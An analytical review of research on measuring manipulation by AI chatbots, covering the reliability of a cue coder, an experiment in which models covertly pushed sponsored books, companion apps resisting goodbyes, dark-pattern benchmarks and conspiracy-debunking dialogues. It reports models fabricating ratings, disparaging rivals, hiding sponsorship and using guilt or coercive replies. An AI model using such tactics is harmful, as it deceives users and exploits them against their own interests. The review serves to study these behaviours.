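The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several positions on whether manipulation must be intentional. On some accounts, a manipulator must intend to lead the other person astray. Marcia Baron argues that it's enough to aim at getting one's way while being reckless about the method. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, seemingly to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention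 of doing so. *Interpersonal Manipulation* analyses manipulation as negligence about whether one's influence reveals reasons to the other person. This allows for unintentional manipulation and, the paper argues, makes manipulation easier to measure.

The encyclopedia considers either dropping the requirement of intent for chatbots or keeping it and denying that they manipulate at all. Less extreme options are to say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or to blame designers who took too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a chatbot's intent could be inferred from the intent of its designers or users, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects.

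None of these is visible in a transcript. In an invented example, a model writes about facial recognition: "Innocent people have gone to jail because of this technology. It could be you next." The model might have worked out that fear would move this user, or it might have written this because such sentences are common in arguments about surveillance. A coder would see the same words in either case. The researchers in this study know about the hidden goal because they wrote it, but someone coding ordinary chatbot logs usually has no access to the instructions behind them.

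Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain why defining manipulation is unsatisfactory both with and without intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if the behaviour is part of the system's reasoning or planning about how to achieve an objective. Checking this may require access to the model's internal picture of the world, which is hard to extract from a language model. But a definition without intent covers too much, including a harmful act that a system tries once at random and never repeats.

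They also discuss a more practical approach, checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that preserve or increase its influence. The simulated conversations come close to such a test. Giving Gemini a persuasive goal, without asking for manipulative cues, raised the cue rate from 1.9% to 22.3%, so the cues don't look accidental. This doesn't prove planning, however. Anyone who argues against facial recognition has to talk about its dangers, and the coder may mistake some ordinary one-sided arguments for appeals to fear. A useful control would be a model that openly argues for one side but is instructed to be fair.

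### How the researchers checked the coder

The researchers drew 499 model responses from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from early versions of the studies. They collected 5,401 labels from crowdworkers, plus labels from experts and their own team. The three comparisons they report gave very different results.

| Material | Coder's labels compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear examples with and without each cue | Labels from two to five experts | Accuracy 0.948, precision 0.928, recall 0.938 |
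| Challenge set | Labels from two people per response | Accuracy 0.573, precision 0.699 |
| A small part of the challenge set | Experts' labels | Alpha 0.15 |

On the same small part of the challenge set, alpha between the experts and laypeople was −0.046.

The coder did very well on clear examples. If the three figures pool the decisions for all eight cues, they imply a kappa of about 0.89 and that the coder wrongly labelled about 4.6% of the examples without the cue. That rate can't hold in the policy conversations. If errors were independent across the eight cues, it would put a false label on 31% of responses that contain no cue, but the coder labelled only 8.8% of all responses under non-explicit steering. Many ordinary responses are presumably further from manipulation than the clear negative examples were. These error rates therefore can't be used to correct the counts. Correcting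 them would require a blind-coded sample of ordinary responses from each condition.

The researchers built the challenge set from responses that an earlier version of the coder had flagged, taking up to 100 per cue. An updated version relabelled them, and two people judged each one using written definitions and examples. Because every response had already been flagged, the set contains no obvious negatives, such as a plain description of a policy. Those usually account for most of a coder's correct answers, so this set is harder to label than ordinary conversation.

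Even so, an accuracy of 0.573 is very low. Suppose the updated coder labelled 50 of 100 responses as manipulative. A precision of 0.699 means that people agreed with about 35 of those labels. An accuracy of 0.573 means that the coder matched people on about 57 responses, so it matched them on only 22 of the 50 it left unlabelled, and people saw the cue in the other 28. Kappa would be about 0.15, and labelling every response as manipulative would have matched people on 63. The coder's actual share of positive labels isn't published, but kappa can't be above about 0.18 whatever that share is.

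The precision figure may be a better guide to the main study than the accuracy figure. Leaving out obvious negatives lowers accuracy a lot but should hardly affect precision, because a coder rarely flags obvious negatives. If people would also reject about three in ten of the flags in the policy conversations, the two headline rates would fall to about 21% and 6%. The headline rates could also be too low, because responses with cues that the earlier coder missed never entered the challenge set, so nobody checked for them.

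### Experts and laypeople

Akbulut and colleagues interpret the two alphas as favourable to the coder, because the experts agreed with it more than with laypeople. The researchers suggest that the coder has learned a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues. They attribute the poor results on the challenge set to the cues themselves, which are partly open to interpretation and have no precise linguistic markers.

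This reading has some merit. Agreement on selected hard cases should be low, and we can't infer from it how often the experts and the coder would agree on ordinary responses. The experts study manipulation and influence, so their judgement probably deserves more weight than that of people who had just read the definitions. Training might also help the laypeople, as it seems to have helped the annotators of the hostage negotiations.

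If two coders each apply a label to half the responses, an alpha of 0.15 means that they agree on about 57 or 58 responses in 100, and an alpha of −0.046 means that they agree on about 48. Guessing would give 50, so the coder agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance. The paper says only that the experts labelled a small number of responses. If they labelled 50, sampling error could move each alpha by almost 0.3 in either direction, so the difference between 0.15 and −0.046 may be due to chance.

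Neither alpha measures stability. To show it, the researchers would have to run the coder several times, or with reworded instructions, and compare the labels. The description "conservative" is easier to defend, because the coder labelled fewer challenge responses than people did unless the share it labelled was above about 71%.

The most useful missing number is how well the experts agreed with one another on the challenge set. An alpha of 0.7 among them would mean that the coder fell far short of a standard people can reach, while 0.2 would mean that the coder did about as well as another expert and that the problem lies in the definitions. The clear examples can't settle this, because experts would be expected to agree on examples chosen for their clarity.

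Coders could disagree about many cases under these definitions. An appeal to fear has to involve an exaggerated or invented danger, othering can include unfair blame, and a false promise has to be highly unlikely to come true. Coders can't judge any of these from a conversation's wording alone. A warning about facial recognition may seem fair to a coder who knows the technology's error rates but seem like fearmongering to another, and a coder's politics could easily influence which blame seems unfair.

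The laypeople's labels are useful evidence because chatbots mostly talk to laypeople. If few of them experience a message as a guilt trip, it may not be putting much pressure on anyone. But some manipulation works only if its targets don't notice it, and in those cases the experts' view should count for more.

The sceptical reading seems stronger for borderline responses. The alphas show that experts and laypeople didn't label them the same way, and that the coder didn't reliably reproduce the experts' labels. They don't show whose labels were correct. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the study the "first empirically validated toolkit" for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world, but "validated" describes the cue coder only in clear cases. King also notes that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

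The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% should be real despite most of these doubts, because the same coder labelled both conditions. Its size is less certain, because a model instructed to use guilt probably does so more blatantly than one that uses it without being told to. If the coder caught 90% of the responses with blatant cues and half of those with subtle ones, and made no false alarms, the true rates would be about 34% and 18%.

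### Cues and changes of mind

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues examined how the presence of each fairly common cue related to participants' beliefs and actions afterwards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and doubt in the environment were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with signing the petition or donating.

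These are simple correlations, so they don't establish cause. The guilt result in the charity dialogues has the same weakness, because persuaders may have used guilt when the listener was already resisting. Differences between countries and topics could also produce the correlations. In the policy studies, American participants strengthened their beliefs more often than British ones, and Indian participants did so least often. If the American topics led to more doubt about the media, doubt would correlate with belief change even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs.

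The comparison between the two kinds of steering is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. These are the results for public policy, with outcome percentages calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| | Told to use cues | Given only a goal | Static cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | not coded |
| Belief grew stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
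| Belief changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The researchers counted a belief as stronger if a participant who started out neutral or on the chatbot's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and as changing sides if a participant who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. Gemini had a larger effect than the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. But having more than three times as many responses with cues made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The researchers conclude that more cues don't necessarily mean more influence, and that neither measure can replace the other.

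That summary fits the policy results better than the health and finance results. In the health studies, 55% of the participants who initially disagreed with Gemini changed sides when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only a goal. Explicit steering also strengthened beliefs significantly more often in both health and finance. It had the higher rate in all 12 comparisons across the three domains, though some of the differences are tiny and only three are significant. The outcomes overlap, so the 12 comparisons aren't independent, but the pattern does suggest that instructions to manipulate have a small effect.

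It is unknown whether the cues caused that effect, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, where they had checked the coder. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, including the ban on misinformation under non-explicit steering. In the health studies, participants found Gemini repetitive and not very helpful, especially under non-explicit steering, and Gemini strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

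The total number of cues isn't very useful for predicting influence. It combines cues that went with more belief change and cues that went with less, so it could be unrelated to belief change even if individual cues had large effects. To test for those effects, the researchers would have to assign single cues at random.

### Why failed attempts may still count

A cue count might matter even if it predicted nothing. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that they have always been bad at understanding contracts and should leave this one to the chatbot. Even if the user ignores the remark and reads the contract, many people would say that the chatbot treated the user badly, because it tried to weaken their confidence in their own judgement instead of giving them a reason.

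Philosophers have several explanations for this reaction. One is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Another, from Claudia Mills, is that manipulators use reasons to produce behaviour without caring whether the reasons are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Its example is a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. She benefits, and the manipulation may be justified, but it would still have been better to help her some other way.

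Some philosophers doubt that a manipulative process is wrong in itself. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since it includes many of the small kindnesses that make social life easier. Sarah Buss denies that the duty not to manipulate people has much to do with autonomy. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On Gibert's view, a company would need to know which right each cue violated before treating its count of cues as a count of wrongs.

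The argument from process also depends on the cues being manipulative, and some of them often aren't. According to the encyclopedia, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously immoral, and graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information. Because the cues don't reliably predict changes of mind, Google DeepMind can't use them as a warning sign without settling such cases. The value of the count therefore depends on whether the coder can distinguish fair appeals to fear or guilt from manipulative ones, and its labels agreed least with anyone else's on borderline responses.

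## Categories built from AI sales conversations

Google DeepMind's coders used cues adapted from research on human manipulation and had to judge whether a warning was exaggerated without an agreed record of the facts. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had an easier task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, because they wrote their categories after reading what AI sales assistants had said about books, and their coders could check the assistants' claims against a shop's catalogue.

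### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The study's 2,012 participants were regular ebook readers in the United States. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to participants and marked them as sponsored. Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that recommended five books at a time and ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2).

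The chatbot had four versions. One only placed the sponsored book first and showed the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three, the model wrote the descriptions and was instructed to steer people towards the sponsored book. The "active persuasion" version had to keep the sponsorship secret but had no limit on how hard it could push. The labelled version warned participants beforehand and marked sponsored books. The concealed version also had to avoid raising suspicion.

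| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Participants who reported bias then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those picks that were sponsored, with participants who reported no bias scored as zero. Someone choosing a book at random would take a sponsored one 20% of the time. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so the increase from 20% to 61.2% must come from how the models presented them.

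### Eleven strategies

To build the list, two researchers separately read a small sample of conversations and wrote free notes on each book description, a method called open coding. They compared notes, grouped recurring patterns, drafted definitions and repeated the process on new conversations until they agreed that the list was stable and complete. Coders label each description of a book separately, so they can record that a single reply praises one title and neglects the next.

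The examples below are invented. They involve a historical mystery rated 3.9 by 2,000 readers and a user who has said they like stories set in Venice.

| Strategy | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Promoting a book* | | |
| Positive Amplification | Stronger praise than the catalogue description warrants | "A dazzling masterpiece. Drop everything and read it." |
| Social Proof | Popularity given as a reason to read | "Two thousand readers can't be wrong." |
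| Personalization | A special fit with the user's stated tastes | "You love Venice, so this is your book." |
| Embellishment | Praise from critics or readers that the catalogue neither confirms nor contradicts | "Critics call it a turning point for the genre." |
| Hard Fabrication | A positive claim that the catalogue contradicts | "It's rated 4.7 stars." |
| Sponsorship Legitimization | Sponsorship presented as a sign of quality | "We sponsor it because it's so good." |
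| *Playing down a rival* | | |
| Active Hedging | Caveats or warnings that put the user off | "Well written, but the pace may test your patience." |
| Understated Description | A flat summary that gives no reason for interest | "A mystery set in Venice." |
| Negative Contrast | An unfavourable comparison with another recommended book | "Next to the first book, this one plods." |
| Negative Embellishment | Unverifiable claims that readers or critics disliked it | "Many people find the ending a let-down." |
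| Negative Fabrication | A negative claim that the catalogue contradicts | "Hardly anyone has reviewed it." |

Salvi and colleagues say that the promotional strategies largely match established work on social influence, citing Cialdini, and that existing frameworks don't cover the disparaging ones. The match looks looser than that, since only Social Proof has a direct counterpart among Cialdini's principles. Personalization resembles commitment when it builds on something the user said earlier, but telling people that a book suits their taste puts little pressure on them to be consistent. Embellishment resembles authority when it cites critics and social proof when it cites readers. Sponsorship Legitimization resembles authority only loosely, at best, since it presents a paid placement as an expert's choice. Positive Amplification and Hard Fabrication have no counterpart in Cialdini's list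 or in Marwell and Schmitt's, because both lists sort appeals by the kind of reason offered, not by whether the claim is true or exaggerated.

Among the disparaging strategies, Active Hedging overlaps with Marwell and Schmitt's negative expertise, because warning that a book is slow means predicting an unpleasant result of choosing it. The other four have no clear counterpart. Understated Description is the most unusual, since it concerns what the persuader leaves out. "A mystery set in Venice" is a fair description, and it looks like steering only beside an enthusiastic paragraph about another book. Although the category came from machine text, human shop assistants surely do this too.

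### When the models had to be discreet

Salvi and colleagues compare the shares of sponsored and non-sponsored book descriptions that use each strategy. Under active persuasion, Positive Amplification was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, Personalization 65 points, Embellishment 43, Social Proof 33 and Hard Fabrication 3. Active Hedging was 55 points more common for non-sponsored books, and Understated Description 42. Adding labels changed little, except that models sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a recommendation.

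When the models had to avoid suspicion, the gap fell to 33 points for Personalization, 38 for Active Hedging and 8 for Understated Description. A gap of 33 points could mean 33% against 0% or 80% against 47%, so the gaps don't show how often each category appeared. But they do compare sponsored with unsponsored books, and the audit of everyday advice had no such comparison. If the label for praise also covered ordinary descriptions, it would cover them for both kinds of book, and the gap would stay small.

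Under concealed persuasion, the detection score fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. The share of participants who reported any bias, 14.6%, was statistically indistinguishable from the 11.7% on the search page. But the few who did report bias were usually right, as 68% of their picks were sponsored, compared with 24% on the search page. Concealment also reduced sponsored picks overall, roughly halving their excess over the 20% expected by chance, from 41 points to 21.

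The researchers describe the models as selectively suppressing some techniques to stay hidden, but this is doubtful for Understated Description because the concealment prompt told the models to give every book a description of similar length. The models only partly obeyed. Sponsored descriptions were still 29 words longer on average, compared with 67 words longer under active persuasion. The fall from 42 points to 8 may therefore reflect the length instruction more than the models' own judgement about what users would notice.

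Active Hedging and Understated Description were also the strategies most closely linked to participants choosing a sponsored book, followed by Personalization. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models influenced choices more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. The evidence for this is thin. The models chose their strategies in response to each user, as the researchers acknowledge, and they praised sponsored books so consistently that there was little variation to compare with participants' choices. When the researchers added general features of the writing, such as length and confidence of tone, to the same analysis, none of the 11 strategies remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Showing people the same five descriptions with and without the caveats would provide stronger evidence.

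### Agreement on 75 descriptions

The two researchers tested the finished codebook by independently labelling 75 new descriptions, which three LLMs (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also labelled. The paper compares the two researchers with each other, the three models with each other, and the labels on which all the models agreed with those on which both researchers agreed. The first column below shows the number of descriptions in which both researchers found the strategy, calculated from the paper's other figures. The other columns show Cohen's kappas.

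| Strategy | Cases | Two people | Three models, average pair | Models' joint label and people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Amplification | 13 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Social Proof | 3 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Personalization | 13 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Embellishment | 8 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Hard Fabrication | 1 or 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Sponsorship Legitimization | 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
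| Active Hedging | 22 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Understated Description | 23 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Negative Contrast | 4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Negative Embellishment | 3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Negative Fabrication | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The models agreed with one another less than the people did, but their joint labels matched the people's very well because a label counted only if all three models gave it. A study that used just one of these models would probably not reach 0.88.

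For Negative Fabrication, the paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 1.00 for both the people and the models. If every label is "absent", observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so alpha is undefined, and the 1.00 is a convention for coders who never disagreed. Two coders who wrote "absent" 75 times without reading the definition would get the same score. Including the category raises mean alpha from 0.87 to 0.88 for the people and from 0.71 to 0.74 for the models. Salvi and colleagues warn that the category's prevalence should be interpreted with caution. Finding no cases in 75 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

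The perfect kappa for Sponsorship Legitimization is barely more informative, since it depends on a single description. If one person had applied the label to one more description, kappa would have dropped to 0.66. Positive Amplification has the same perfect score with 13 cases, which is much better evidence of agreement.

### Why the coders agreed more

Even so, these figures are higher than those for the imported lists. Annotators using the forty-technique list in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit reached an average kappa of 0.597 on AI responses after discussing their disagreements. The three models that coded the charity appeals reached only 0.38 to 0.54 on exact strategies.

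Narrower definitions probably helped. For each strategy, the codebook lists what counts and what doesn't. For example, stating a book's rating counts as Social Proof only if the rating serves as a reason to read the book. The kappa between the two people was lowest for Understated Description, which requires coders to judge how much effort went into a sentence. This strategy had the most cases, so a shortage of cases can't explain the low kappa.

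The task was also easier than coding ordinary advice. Each text was a short description of one book, and the prompt for active persuasion included an instruction not to be afraid to be explicit. A coder can pick out one lavish description among four plain ones without a subtle definition. Google DeepMind's coder also did very well on clear examples before failing on borderline ones.

Access to the catalogue seems to explain less of the agreement. Three of the models' four lowest kappas were for Embellishment, Hard Fabrication and Negative Embellishment, the categories where checking claims against a record should have helped most. At least one model flagged Hard Fabrication in seven or eight of the 75 descriptions, and all three agreed on only one or two of those. The catalogue helps more with validity, because it lets coders identify some false claims, which the coder of the money-seeking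 agent's messages could rarely do from the transcript alone. But the catalogue is incomplete. Many of these books are famous, so a model may know from its training that critics admired one and say so. If the catalogue doesn't mention this, the coder must label the true statement as Embellishment.

Agreement may also be high because the two people who tested the codebook seem to be the two who wrote it, and they tested it after several rounds of settling their differences. In an earlier comparison, teams coding propaganda agreed much better within teams than across them, so new coders would probably score below 0.87 here.

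The other concerns the models, whose input included a field stating whether each book was sponsored, with instructions to ignore it. If a fifth of the test sample was sponsored, as in the full experiment, it contained 15 sponsored descriptions. If all 13 cases of Positive Amplification were among them, a coder that applied that label to every sponsored book without reading the text would agree with the human coders at a kappa of about 0.91, higher than the models' 0.87. The validation therefore can't show that the models relied on the praise rather than the field. Deleting the field and recoding a few hundred descriptions would test this with little work.

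### Replies to goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, built a list around a single moment. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

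- Premature exit: suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.
- Fear of missing out: hinting at something the user will get by staying.
- Emotional neglect: implying that the departure hurts the chatbot.
- Emotional pressure to respond: asking questions that demand an answer.
- Ignoring the user's intent to exit: carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye.
- Physical or coercive restraint: writing as if the user can't leave without permission, for example by describing a character who grabs the user's arm.

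The paper's headline rate of 37.4% is an average over five apps, whose rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The average excludes Flourish, a wellness app with no such replies. Including Flourish, the rate across all 1,200 replies is 31%.

Alpha was between 0.91 and 0.99 for the five apps, and 1 for Flourish, where again there was no case to agree on. The 200 blank labels are still some evidence of discriminant validity, because the coders didn't see manipulation in every goodbye. That evidence is weaker because they had predicted the result for Flourish and, as far as the paper indicates, knew which app they were reading. They also developed the categories on the same replies they then counted, and analysed only the replies they agreed on, so the results leave out the ambiguous cases.

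De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics by random assignment, which the studies of guilt and donations could not do. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people sent a goodbye and received one scripted reply. In a later study, 1,137 others read the same replies, except that the neutral one was plainer. Their ratings included how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
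|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did, though many of the extra messages people sent only repeated that they were leaving. A promise of one more thing to say held people longest and put nobody off, while the needy and coercive replies made many want to quit. A single "manipulation" label would have hidden these differences, which is a good argument for keeping the categories separate. However, each tactic was represented by only one message, so the results could be due to the wording of those five messages as much as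 to the tactics.

It's debatable how far these tactics are specific to machines. "I exist solely for you" would be an odd thing for a person to say, but it works much like Marwell and Schmitt's altruism tactic, in which the persuader badly needs the listener's help. Some participants compared the chatbot to clingy friends and former partners when they discussed the study on Reddit.

### Dark patterns in chatbots

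*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of a dark pattern from web design, where it means a feature that manipulates users against their own intentions, often for profit. The researchers adapted three known patterns and added three for chatbots, mainly by considering what a company selling chatbot subscriptions has an incentive to do. The six categories are brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), user retention (fostering a sense of friendship), sycophancy, anthropomorphization (presenting the chatbot as a person), harmful generation and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased).

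DarkBench tested 14 models on 660 prompts and found the dark pattern each prompt targeted in 48% of responses on average, from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns, so the rates don't show how often they occur in everyday use. In one prompt for user retention, a lonely user says they could really use a friend and asks for encouraging words, and a kind reply could easily count as a dark pattern.

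Three LLMs did the labelling, and the researchers compared each with human annotators. Kappa was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful generation but only 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias, 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking and 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy. The paper's overall kappas, 0.70 to 0.75, are higher than the averages across the six categories, 0.58 to 0.66. Harmful generation also raises those averages, though writing a dangerous essay on request isn't a way of persuading the user. These results suggest that categories made for AI can be as hard to apply as Cialdini's.

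Liu, Jing and colleagues judged that six categories missed too much, so *DarkBench+* extends the list to ten, with 24 subcategories. Two of the new categories apply only to models that display their reasoning. Credibility hijacking means presenting the reasoning so that the answer seems more reliable than it is, and sophistry means using fallacies or selective evidence within the reasoning. Ten such models did each of these in about 27% of tests. Displayed reasoning could plausibly influence people in ways that lists of human tactics don't cover. But the definition of sophistry requires the model to mislead deliberately, and a coder can't tell from the text whether it did.

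### What a new list can't be compared with

Results from the two benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model. Llama 3 70B showed dark patterns in 61% of responses on the first and about 30% on the English version of the second. Its rate for anthropomorphization, a category in both, went from 60% to zero. The model presumably hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the new prompts, definitions and coders. The average rates of 28% to 29% that Liu and colleagues report across nearly 40 models are therefore not evidence of an improvement on the earlier 48%.

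Comparing AI with people is harder still, because none of these studies applied its categories to human speakers. "You're leaving already?" is a normal thing for a host to say to a guest. We can't tell whether companion apps respond to goodbyes this way unusually often without knowing how often friends do. A study that uses Cialdini's principles can at least compare its figures with earlier ones for people, even if different coders produced them.

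The bookshop list may not transfer easily to other AI conversations either. Negative Contrast applies only when there are rival options, both kinds of fabrication only when there is a record to check against, and Sponsorship Legitimization only when there is a sponsor. In a conversation about mortgages, a chatbot might have a duty to attach warnings to four of five loans, yet a coder could label every warning as Active Hedging. Coders apply these new lists, like the imported ones, to single messages, so the lists don't cover features of a whole conversation.

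Researchers could collect the missing human comparison by giving booksellers the same catalogue and a commission on randomly chosen titles. Coders could then label the booksellers' and chatbots' recommendations without knowing which were which. If the booksellers also described each rival title in one flat sentence, Understated Description would be an ordinary sales technique that the older lists had missed.

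## What message categories miss in debates over conspiracies and politics

Coders apply even the newer lists to one message at a time, so the labels don't show what the user thinks the chatbot is, or how much evidence it has presented by the end of a conversation. Experiments on conspiracy theories and politics give some idea of how much these omissions matter, because they pair thousands of transcripts with ratings of each person's beliefs before and after the conversation.

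### DebunkBot

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, now known as DebunkBot, which had their reasons in its prompt and tried to talk them out of the belief. A control group chatted with the same model about a neutral topic.

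Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. That was about a fifth of its starting level, and the first study found no sign of a rebound two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false.

*Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found mismatches between the screening rules in the article and those in the published analysis. The main analyses in their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

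### What unconvinced participants wrote

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, reread the transcripts and paid particular attention to people who resisted. They argue that an analysis of messages alone leaves out four things about the user:

- The mental model of the source: what users assume the system knows, how they think it produces answers and whose interests they think it serves.
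- Anthropomorphism: crediting the chatbot with human qualities. Research on people who treat computers as social actors mostly concerns flattering qualities, but some participants found the chatbot naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."
- Folk theories of AI: everyday explanations of how such systems work. Several participants argued some version of "All AI chatbots are programmed by liberals."
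- Epistemic literacy: skill in judging machine claims, including knowing when to check one.

Other participants objected to the whole exercise. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," wrote one.

A coder who read only the chatbot's messages would miss all of this, but the four concepts would be hard to use as categories. The remark about liberal programmers is both a folk theory and a mental model of whose interests the chatbot serves. Another participant wrote, "I think you're an AI model that can't distinguish nuance". Wardle and colleagues treat this as an accusation of human-like gullibility, though it could just as well be a belief about software. Their article gives examples but doesn't report how common each kind of remark was or how well coders agreed. It would be simpler to start by marking every user turn that comments on the chatbot, and to sort the comments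 only if coders can agree on how.

It's also unclear whether such beliefs cause resistance. Someone who has already decided not to budge may cite the chatbot's politics as an excuse, much as charity workers may have turned to guilt only after a refusal. Measuring beliefs before the conversation gives better evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) pooled three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger reduction in belief, but the chatbot still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

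Other studies also find large differences between users. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), over half of liberals and a third of conservatives resisted a chatbot whose values clashed with theirs. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, analysed both ChatGPT's messages and their readers. How credible readers found the messages depended mainly on the readers' own characteristics, including age, familiarity with ChatGPT and acceptance of climate science. Users can also misjudge a chatbot's claims. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong.

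Wardle and colleagues also noticed that DebunkBot often used techniques such as open questions, affirmations and summaries, which come from motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Its short prompt included an instruction to help people reflect but did not mention any of these techniques. A coder would probably have labelled them, correctly, as rapport, but the labels would not show whether the techniques contributed to the effect.

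### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* tests this by changing the chatbot's instructions or how researchers introduced it to participants. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Usual instructions | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
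| Instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Usual instructions | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence did credibly worse than the usual one. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of more than half the usual effect, so warmth or apparent neutrality may still have made smaller contributions. The instructions for the version without evidence removed several things at once, including facts, citations and counterarguments, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

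GPT-4o also rated the chatbot's first messages on 16 persuasion strategies. The researchers got the list by repeatedly asking GPT-4 Turbo how it would dissuade a believer. Most are familiar human techniques, such as building rapport, telling stories and citing experts, which isn't surprising from a model trained on human writing. The researchers grouped the strategies statistically into five families. Belief fell more when the chatbot made heavier use of facts and of sources, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference.

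This result looks better for strategy labels than the one from the charity dialogues, where categories of appeal barely predicted donations. It probably helped that the researchers deliberately varied how much evidence the chatbot used, and that GPT-4o rated each strategy on four levels, from none to high. A yes-or-no label would have marked nearly every ordinary debunking message as using evidence, hiding most of the variation.

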